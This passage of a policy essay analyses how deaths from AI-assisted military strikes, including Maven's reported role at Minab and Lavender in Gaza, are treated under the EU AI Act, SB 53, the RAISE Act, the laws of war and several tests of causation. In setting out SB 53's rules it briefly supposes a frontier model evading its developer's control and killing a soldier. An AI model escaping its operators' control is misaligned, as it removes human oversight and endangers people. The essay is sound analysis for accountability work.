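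Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog dates this wording to the final stages of the negotiations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the exclusion and the one-death threshold both remain in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

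Despite the word "exclusively", the exclusion also covers most military use of software that has civilian customers. The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, make this clear. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a civilian system falls outside the Act when an army uses it for military purposes. A company that sells one product to both armies and police forces must make the product comply, but the armies' use of it remains excluded. If police in an EU country used a high-risk system and one person died as a result, the provider would have to report the death, but the Act would not require anyone to report deaths, however many, from an army's military use of the same system.

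Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, who warns that the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred and that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both uses. Recital 24 does address them, but recitals only help to interpret a law and are not binding. The blurring matters most for uses such as border surveillance, and less for air strikes abroad, which are military under any interpretation.

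The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI and human rights applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, which would normally include a defence ministry and its contractors. But Article 3 unconditionally excludes matters of national defence. It also lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law. For everything else, governments must ensure accountability for harm but can choose how.

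### California, New York and the 50-person threshold

California's SB 53 covers far fewer AI systems. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 dead and 25 seriously injured would meet the threshold.

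The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder if a person had done it. When a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services as a "critical safety incident".

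Legislators added the exception for lawful federal activity by amendment, as one of several exemptions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It is narrower than the EU's exclusion because it doesn't cover foreign armies or unlawful American strikes. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the Minab school was a war crime, in which case the exception would not apply. But a developer has only 15 days to report, and a court is unlikely to rule that quickly, so the developer would have to decide for itself whether its customer had broken the law.

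SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, a single death or injury, for incidents that result from loss of control over a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The exception for federal activity is part of the definition of catastrophic risk and is not repeated for these incidents, so a developer might have to report a model that escaped its operators' control during a military operation and killed one soldier. If the operation were classified, though, the developer might never learn of the incident.

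New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same threshold, list of things the model must have done and federal exception as SB 53. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, and after a strike it could point to the officer who approved it. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

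California and New York might not tell the public about a particular death. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### One strike under two laws

Suppose an American aircraft bombs a building in the Middle East and kills 100 people, most of them civilians. A decision-support system that uses a large language model from a Californian company had recommended the building as a target. An officer looked at the recommendation for a minute and approved it.

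SB 53 applies only if the language model is a frontier model, which this example assumes. If the system had instead relied on a program like Lavender, which only scores people, the law would almost certainly not apply, because such a program is not a general-purpose model. The death toll is twice the threshold, and nominating the building probably counts as a material contribution.

The strike does not meet SB 53's requirements for what the model must have done. The model did not help anyone make a chemical or nuclear weapon, and it did not evade anyone's control. The remaining category is conduct without meaningful human oversight, and the officer's approval probably rules that out. A lawyer could argue that one minute is too short for meaningful oversight, since SB 53 does not define "meaningful". But the conduct would also have to be a crime such as murder if a person had done it, and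 killing people in a lawful attack is not murder. The federal exception also excludes the strike if it was lawful.

Removing the federal exception would therefore make little difference to whether a strike like this one qualifies. A strike by a foreign army would be little different, because the officer's approval would still count against it. An attack by an autonomous weapon running on a frontier model would come closer to qualifying, but only if the attack was also criminal.

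The EU's AI Act treats an incident as serious if an AI system contributes, even indirectly, to a single death. A fatal AI-assisted strike meets that definition, but Article 2(3) excludes military uses from the Act. Even without that exclusion, the provider would have to report the strike only if the system was high-risk and on the EU market. The strike would also have to occur in a member state, since that state's authority receives the report. Gaza, Iran, Iraq and Ukraine are not member states, so removing the exclusion would bring hardly any of the known deaths into the EU's reporting system.

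### Why lawmakers left out the armed forces

One reason for these exclusions is that the bodies that wrote the laws have limited powers. Recital 24 cites the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. The European Commission (2025) similarly attributes the convention's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute. California's legislators probably had a similar concern, since a US state has little authority over the federal armed forces. These are good reasons for those bodies to leave out military use, but they don't apply to a national parliament, which has the power to require its own army to report.

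Recital 24 also refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. A public report on a strike could reveal what an army can detect and how quickly, but a report doesn't have to be public. California already keeps its incident reports confidential and lets developers remove information from their published safety documents to protect national security. An army could similarly report to an inspector with a security clearance.

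The most substantial reason is that international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework", already governs the use of force. This is a strong argument, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident would be almost useless in war. Weapons are meant to kill, so nearly every successful attack with an AI system would qualify. The laws of war distinguish lawful from unlawful killing, and a commander who commits a war crime can go to prison. It is a separate question whether those laws also meet the need for a record of AI's part.

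### What the laws of war and military reviews ask

Human Rights Watch sets out attackers' main duties in its briefing for the UN talks. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and assess how many civilians the attack is likely to harm. They must not carry out attacks whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Most of these rules appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the basic precautions binding on all sides as customary law.

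Human Rights Watch argues that these duties assume an attacker can foresee how its tools will behave. On that view, an army that relies on poorly tested software may break the law even if an attack harms no civilians. This is stricter than the AI Act, which requires providers to report an incident only after harm has occurred.

None of these duties expressly requires an army to record which program nominated a target. The protocol requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them, but a review completed before a strike cannot document who died in it. To establish what a commander knew, a war-crimes investigator might ask what the software displayed, but only if somebody suspects a crime. If software helps an army find an ammunition depot and the guards die in a lawful attack, the investigator has no crime to examine.

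Human rights law is another possible basis for keeping records. Human Rights Watch argues that the law also applies in wartime, and that governments cannot give victims a proper remedy without being open about the systems they used. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a general right to a remedy rather than a specific rule about software.

Military reviews of civilian harm come closer to counting deaths, but American reviewers have not examined the targeting software. The military said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped prepare the strike that killed al-Rawi. The reviews also leave out enemy soldiers. However, the inquiry into the Minab strike reportedly did examine the reliance on Maven, so investigators can look into the software.

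The laws of war determine whether the attacks that caused these deaths were lawful, but they do not ensure that anyone finds out how many people died in AI-assisted attacks. For now, that work is left to journalists, outside researchers and the voluntary databases that depend on them.

### Proposals to close the gap

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 that were not limited to governments. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. It also wanted governments to immediately disclose what part AI plays in their use of force, to require that people can trace the systems' outputs, and to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing attacks afterwards.

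The moratorium is unlikely, since Human Rights Watch itself observes that many states see adopting military AI as a strategic necessity. The proposals on disclosure and tracing are more promising for counting deaths, because an army could adopt them without giving up its software. But informal exchanges do not bind anyone. Human Rights Watch criticizes earlier international declarations on military AI for their abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing obligations.

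Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for longer, but a treaty based on the current draft would leave out most of the deaths at issue. It might cover a drone that searches for its own targets, but not decision-support systems such as Lavender or Maven. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could add decision-support systems to these talks, set up a separate process for them, or take no specific approach to them. They think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of these choices, and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

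Adding decision-support systems to the negotiation on autonomous weapons would use an existing forum and its expertise, but it would also burden talks that have yet to produce binding rules on those weapons. A separate process seems better suited to record-keeping, because the practical problem with decision-support systems is establishing what a person saw and relied on. With an autonomous weapon, there may have been no such person at the moment of attack.

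Russia and the United States have long resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. This argument is stronger against new limits on weapons than against better records. A government that believes existing law is enough still needs evidence that its forces obeyed it, and the software's output is part of that evidence. Armies may have a less principled objection to good records, which could help convict their own officers.

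Human Rights Watch describes military AI as networked and layered, with several systems feeding into one another. A duty to log every contribution could therefore leave investigators sorting through many trivial entries about translated messages and sorted images. A narrower rule could require a record only when software first proposed the target or estimated the civilian harm. That record could also include the reviewing officer's name, the time spent on the review and the evidence on the screen.

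The most concrete proposal for official reporting is the amendment in the US Congress that calls for a report on AI's use in the strikes on Iran. But the report would cover only one campaign of just over three months, and the department that carried out the strikes would write it.

An independent investigation would avoid that conflict of interest. The UN's fact-finding mission could count the dead at Minab and assess the attack's legality without American cooperation, but it would need Maven's logs to find out what the system displayed and what the officer did with that information. No current rule obliges the United States to hand over those logs.

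## The same deaths under different tests of causation

People who had Maven's complete logs could still disagree about whether AI caused the deaths at Minab, because they may be using different tests of causation. Under the but-for test, a cause is anything without which the death would not have happened. Under a test from the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, a free and informed human decision replaces whatever came before it as the cause. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern grade causes by how close each came to being decisive. Fault tests trace a death to the people whose wrongful conduct created the risk of it.

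### Why the but-for test cannot pick one culprit

Courts in English-speaking countries mostly use the but-for test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test is appealing because it identifies what made a difference. If the children at Minab would have died without Maven, removing Maven would not have saved them, and a government needs to know that when deciding whether to keep the software.

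Suppose the strike on the school required a stale record, a software recommendation and an officer's approval. With a correct record, Maven would have had no reason to recommend the site. Without the recommendation, planners would not have considered it that day, and without the approval, nobody would have fired. Each of the three is then a but-for cause of all 157 deaths, and the test provides no way to rank them. "AI caused 157 deaths" and "a record-keeping error caused 157 deaths" would both be true, but adding the two figures would count every victim twice.

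Under the but-for test, the deaths have many more causes than these three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that timber in Scotland and oxygen in the air over England were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. By the same logic, whoever decided to open a school beside a military compound is a but-for cause of the Minab deaths. The test is good for ruling factors out, but another principle is needed to choose among the rest.

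The test can also rule out too much. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary, so neither counts as a cause. Courts reject that result. The same problem would arise if Maven and an analyst had independently proposed the same building. Some lawyers therefore count a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. One such set contains Maven's recommendation, the record and the approval, and another contains the analyst's proposal in place of Maven's recommendation. Both proposals then count as causes, which is sensible, but the list of causes becomes even longer.

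Causation is also hard to prove. In one American case, a crewman drowned after falling from a tug that had no life preserver, and the court had to guess whether anyone would have thrown one in time. At Minab, investigators would have to guess what planners would have done without Maven. They would also have to decide whether "without Maven" means the procedures of 2016, a larger staff of analysts, or another company's software. Courts usually treat something that brings a death forward as a cause of it. By that standard, if planners without Maven would have hit a full school three days later, Maven still caused the deaths on 28 February, although it did not change how many children died.

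### When a human decision breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré found that people ordinarily call a necessary condition a cause only if it is a free, informed and voluntary human act, or an abnormal event or coincidence. Other conditions are background. A later act or event of either kind breaks the causal chain, and the earlier ones become background too. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and just as the fire is dying, someone else deliberately pours oil on it. On their account, only the second person caused the forest fire.

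On this view, a commander who approves a strike is like the person with the oil, and the software that proposed the target is a background condition. Defenders of decision-support systems argue similarly. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence technology, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran describing the Gospel as a tool for commanders "who may choose to disregard the recommendations".

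In the test's favour, it stops a commander from blaming a machine for the commander's own decision, and it seems to match how people think. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* draws on experimental psychology and concludes that Hart and Honoré's principles of choice and abnormality are "empirically well-founded". These principles may help explain why many question writers for AI disaster forecasts count only deaths that follow from a malfunction, which is an abnormal event, or exclude deaths that follow from a human decision.

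An approval breaks the chain of causation only if it is free and informed. Under the legal doctrine, the later person must not act under coercion or legal duty, and must usually intend the harm or be reckless about it. Carelessness is not enough. An officer who approved the Minab strike after seeing a record of a naval facility did not knowingly choose to attack a school, so the approval would break the chain only if that officer was reckless. The UN mission found that the United States was reckless, but it did not have the evidence to say who saw what.

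In Gaza, officers who had to treat the software's nomination of a target essentially as an order were hardly free, and those who did not look at the intelligence were not informed. But the commanders who adopted the lists reportedly knew the error rate. Their decision was free and informed, but it came before the nominations, so it could not break the causal chain from nomination to death. It makes the commanders a cause of the deaths without ruling out the software as another.

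Even where Hart and Honoré's test works, it treats the causal chain as either whole or broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that causal influence often fades gradually. An officer who has 20 seconds per name differs by degree from one who has two hours and the original intercepts, but the test requires a line somewhere between them.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces a yes-or-no answer about causation with a number. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

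If a strike would not have happened without the software's recommendation, the software's degree of responsibility is 1. If an analyst would have proposed the target anyway, the degree falls to 1/2, because the analyst's readiness to propose it would have to change before the strike depended on the recommendation. If two analysts would each have proposed it, the degree would be 1/3.

These numbers depend on how much detail the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In a simple model, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If the model also records whose rock hit, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's didn't, and Suzy's degree is then 1. It returns to 1/2 if Billy never misses and the model therefore excludes cases where he throws and misses. Likewise,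 if Maven proposed a building first and the analyst therefore never did, the software's degree could be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we hold the analyst's inaction fixed.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether an analyst would have proposed the Minab school as a target on the same day. Chockler and Halpern's method can account for this doubt by averaging the software's degree of responsibility over both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If there were a 60% chance that an analyst would have proposed the school (an invented figure), the software's expected degree of responsibility would be 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7.

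"Responsibility and Blame", a 2004 paper by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines a person's degree of blame as their average responsibility across the situations they thought possible, or should have thought possible, before acting, weighted by how likely each was. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet, the one who fired it is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By this definition, an officer who had no reason to doubt Maven's record would bear little blame for the deaths at Minab, while one who should have checked the record's date would bear much more.

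This approach is attractive because it still counts the software as a cause when a backup existed, without treating it as if it had acted alone. Chockler (2016) adds in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

But degrees of responsibility cannot be used to divide the 157 deaths between people and software, because they need not add up to 1. If the stale record, the recommendation and the approval were all necessary at Minab, each has a degree of 1, and the three add up to 3. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for the measure. They suggest giving causes different weights, but there is no obvious way to weigh a recommendation against an approval.

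American courts often reject the idea that one wrongdoer's responsibility shrinks because another also caused the injury. The measure based on this idea would also let an army halve its software's responsibility by employing an analyst to duplicate the software's work, even if the same people died.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) reviews a later refinement that considers what is normal, because people tend to pick out unusual factors as causes. This could make the software less likely to count as a cause of the deaths at Minab, since it was unusual for a school to be listed as a naval facility, while Maven routinely recommended sites from the target database. But as armies come to rely on such software, its recommendations will seem more normal, and people may be less inclined to call them causes even if they contribute to more deaths.

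### Fault

Fault tests begin with wrongful conduct. One version, harm within the risk, requires the harm to be of the kind that made the conduct wrongful. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death is outside that risk. The deaths at Minab closely fit this test. Leaving old entries in a target database is dangerous because the military may attack a place that is no longer a military site, which is what happened there.

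Fault also makes the counterfactual easier to judge, because investigators can imagine the same war with one careless act corrected instead of the whole war without Maven. The children would very probably have lived if somebody had compared the record with a recent satellite image or a public map, since the school's separate entrances and play area had been visible for years.

The main reason to prefer a fault test is that it identifies people who could have acted differently and whom the threat of punishment might influence. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes extending criminal liability along the whole chain, potentially to developers and procurement officers. It proposes that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the commanders who use them, and that people be liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways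 that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

The comparison with subordinates is imperfect because commanders are supposed to prevent or punish their soldiers' crimes, and nobody can punish a program. But the proposal would help where the person who approved a strike knew little and the person who designed the procedure knew a lot.

Fault is a seriously flawed way to count AI-caused deaths. Only people can be guilty in law, so a strict fault test would always count zero. It would also miss deaths in lawful attacks on targets that an army would not have found without software.

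### Extra deaths over a whole campaign

Nobody needs to trace individual deaths to estimate how many more people died because an army used AI. It is enough to compare the campaign with the one that would have taken place otherwise. Let S be the number of strikes and d the average number of deaths per strike, with a subscript 0 for the campaign without AI and 1 for the campaign with it. Then:

Extra deaths = (S₁ − S₀)·d₀ + S₁·(d₁ − d₀)

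The first part, the effect of volume, is the number of additional strikes multiplied by the old number of deaths per strike. The second part is any change in deaths per strike multiplied by the total number of strikes.

The figures in this table are hypothetical, and the deaths are all civilian. For simplicity, only the software's accuracy changes the number of deaths per strike.

| | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths | Extra deaths | From volume | From accuracy |
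|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | | | |
| With a less accurate tool | 250 | 2.2 | 550 | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| With a more accurate tool | 250 | 1.5 | 375 | 175 | 300 | −125 |

With the less accurate tool, 350 more people die than without AI, 300 because of the extra strikes and 50 because of the lower accuracy. The more accurate tool cuts deaths per strike by a quarter, but 175 more people still die than without AI. To keep the total at 200, deaths per strike would have to fall by 60%, to 0.8. A military can therefore correctly claim that its software makes each strike safer for civilians even though the software increases the number of civilians killed.

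The split between volume and accuracy is partly a convention. Thirty of the 550 deaths resulted from the combination of more strikes and lower accuracy. The formula assigns these to accuracy, but an analyst could equally assign them to volume and report 330 for volume and 20 for accuracy, with the same total of 350.

That total is also a net figure. If all 200 people who would have died without AI are among the 550 who died with it, AI was a but-for cause of 350 deaths. If the software led the army to entirely different places, AI was a but-for cause of all 550 deaths, and 200 other people survived because of AI.

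Several legal scholars think volume is the larger danger. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues that AI widens the category of people and things an army can target, resulting in "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". They also note that a strike is "precise" in the technical sense if it hits what it was aimed at, which would make the missiles at Minab precise.

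Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, makes a related argument about strikes that break no rule. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require an army to attack all of them. In the past, armies spared many targets because they lacked the capacity to find and hit them. To illustrate, he compares a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if all of these targets were lawful, far more people could die. One remedy he discusses is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit.

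S₀ and d₀ are the hardest numbers to find because they describe a campaign that never happened. The figures for Somalia before Maven are a poor substitute, since the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shereshevsky calls it an open question whether states without such systems would still attack as widely as they could. If, without the software, Israel would have carried out nearly as many strikes in Gaza and killed more people in each, AI could have added few deaths or even reduced the total. If a shortage of targets would instead have slowed the bombing, the extra deaths from AI could number in the thousands.

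### How often people overrule the software

The claim that a human decision removes AI from the causes of a death depends on whether reviewers reliably reject bad recommendations. If they accept nearly everything, their approval is closer to a formality than a meaningful choice.

Many legal writers assume that military personnel accept nearly everything a targeting system recommends. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, writes that personnel under time pressure typically favour action and do not thoroughly verify a system's output. Shereshevsky objects that scholars often repeat this claim without evidence and overlook the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine even when it is right.

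He and two colleagues tested the claim on Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Their two experiments used a replica of a real targeting system and had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information about the basis for a recommendation eliminated this difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

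This is the most relevant experiment, because the participants were soldiers and the task was approving strikes. But people could be warier of software than of a human colleague, and reject more of its recommendations, yet still approve most of the wrong ones. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them and that nobody would die.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After each answer, most participants received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

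In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, and the public had an estimated 18.2% chance.

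Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably exaggerates their distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject almost all the correct advice they received. The figure more likely includes people who kept their first answer because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

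*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports another experiment, which found much more deference, this time to a robot adviser in simulated drone strikes. According to *Study*, a summary from the researchers' university, UC Merced, participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and the researchers urged them to treat the exercise as real. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time. After the robot gave unreliable advice, their final choices were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

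At the other extreme, the Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The participants seemed confident in what they could see for themselves. The centre warns against concluding that such tools would have no effect in a real battle.

The studies differ too much to give a single rate at which people overrule the software. One plausible reading is that people resist bad advice when they can check it with their own eyes. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and the Australian participants trusted their own perception. An analyst looking at a risk score based on thousands of phone records has no comparable way to check it. The Israeli experiment fits this reading less well, because its participants were warier of the software when they had less information.

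If reviewers in Gaza had wrongly accepted names at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, about 300 of the roughly 3,700 people whom Lavender may have wrongly marked would have remained on the list. But officers described checking the target's sex, which could not have removed any wrongly marked men. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that operators had only seconds to decide, and think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the soldiers' orders mattered more than their psychology. Kahn and colleagues also note that procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm without any individual bias.

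None of these experiments reproduces what reportedly went wrong at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. People make what psychologists call an error of omission when they fail to act because a system gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

A reviewer also cannot overrule a choice that never appears on the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when a military values speed over deliberation, AI-enabled workflows narrow the options long before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. A commander could reject half of the recommended targets and still not know that the software had filtered out evidence of a school.

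The *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988 has been studied thoroughly, yet accounts of it reach opposite conclusions. Crootof uses it as an example of a crew trusting a misleading display, while Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. Investigators cannot tell whether users trusted a system too much or too little unless they can reconstruct what it displayed and how the users interpreted it.

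Under Hart and Honoré's test, whether a reviewer's approval removes AI from the causes of a death depends on what that reviewer could see and whether they could refuse. The evidence does not support a general rule that approval removes AI from the causes, or that approval is always given without real review.

### Five cases under five rules

The table applies five rules to the cases in Gaza, Iraq, Iran and Ukraine: the OECD's definition of an AI incident, Metaculus's malfunction questions, Carlini's question about deaths for which an AI is at fault, Eterevsky's clause on unintended military strikes, and California's SB 53. It leaves out the rules' deadlines and minimum numbers of deaths, because otherwise the death toll alone would decide most answers.

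| Case | OECD definition | Malfunction | Primary cause | Unintended strike | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Yes: software helped to find targets | No: commanders reportedly knew of the errors and accepted them | No: commanders set the policy | No: officers approved the strikes and expected civilian deaths | No: Lavender is not a frontier model |
| Al-Rawi | Unknown: nobody has proved that Maven was used | Unknown: Maven's output is secret | No: people reportedly checked every step | Unknown: the intended target is not public | No: no sign of a frontier model |
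| Minab | Yes: officials say Maven recommended the site | No: the rule excludes human negligence | Unknown: the depth of the human review is not public | Unknown: the US meant to hit the building but apparently not the children | Unknown: Claude's part and the quality of oversight are unclear |
| Ukrainian test | Yes, if the supplier's account is right | No: the drones did what their operators wanted | No: the operators sent them to kill | No: the operators intended the attack | No: no sign of a frontier model |
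| Zaporizhzhia | Yes: software reportedly guided the drone | Unknown: the drone crashed, but perhaps not because of its AI | No: people chose to attack a petrol station | Unknown: the operators intended an attack, but not at that wall | No: no sign of a frontier model |

All four cells marked "yes" are in the database column. The Ukrainian test is marked "no" in every other column, although its software had more control over who died than the software in Gaza, Iraq or Iran.

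If the thresholds are restored, al-Rawi and both Ukrainian cases are too small to meet the threshold in any of the three forecast questions. Minab passes the 100-death threshold but not the 1,000-death one. Gaza could pass either, but only if strikes over weeks or months count as one event.

The answers for Gaza apply to the campaign as a whole and might differ for some individual strikes. If a tracking program followed a phone to a target's brother instead of the target, and the officer had no reason to suspect the mistake, the brother's death could count as an unintended result of a malfunction. Finding out how often this happened would require the army's strike records.

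The al-Rawi row depends mostly on whether Maven helped to find the target near him, which is unknown. If it did, his death meets the OECD definition. If it did not, the OECD cell and the two other unknown cells become "no". The primary-cause cell is "no" either way, if Centcom's Schuyler Moore was right that people checked each step. The AI Incident Database's editors could record the case without waiting for proof.

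For Minab, the answer in the primary-cause cell depends on whether anyone properly reviewed the target. Under Carlini's rule, an engineer is at fault if they know that an AI makes mistakes but review its design and sign it off, while the AI is at fault if nobody reviewed the design. The answer would be "no" if records showed that an analyst had examined recent images and missed the school. If they showed that everyone had relied on Maven, the case for "yes" would be stronger, though the people who set up that procedure would still bear much of the fault. The Manifold market on 1,000 deaths has a looser rule on shared responsibility. Minab could satisfy that rule, though not the market's threshold, if a suitable published source attributed enough of the blame to Maven's recommendation.

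The SB 53 cell for Minab is probably "no", even if Claude contributed, because somebody approved the strike.

In Zaporizhzhia, flight data from the drone that killed the three civilians might show whether its AI software, a mechanical fault or the wind sent it into the wall. That would be enough to fill in the malfunction cell, but not the unintended-strike cell. Eterevsky's rule also requires that the strike would not have happened under manual direction, and a pilot might have steered round the building and killed more people at the petrol station.

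The same requirement makes the unintended-strike cell for Minab the hardest to fill, because filling it requires knowing whether officers working without Maven would have chosen the same building from the same outdated list. That would remain unknown even if Eterevsky clarified whether "unintended" refers to the strike or to its victims and the Pentagon published Maven's logs.
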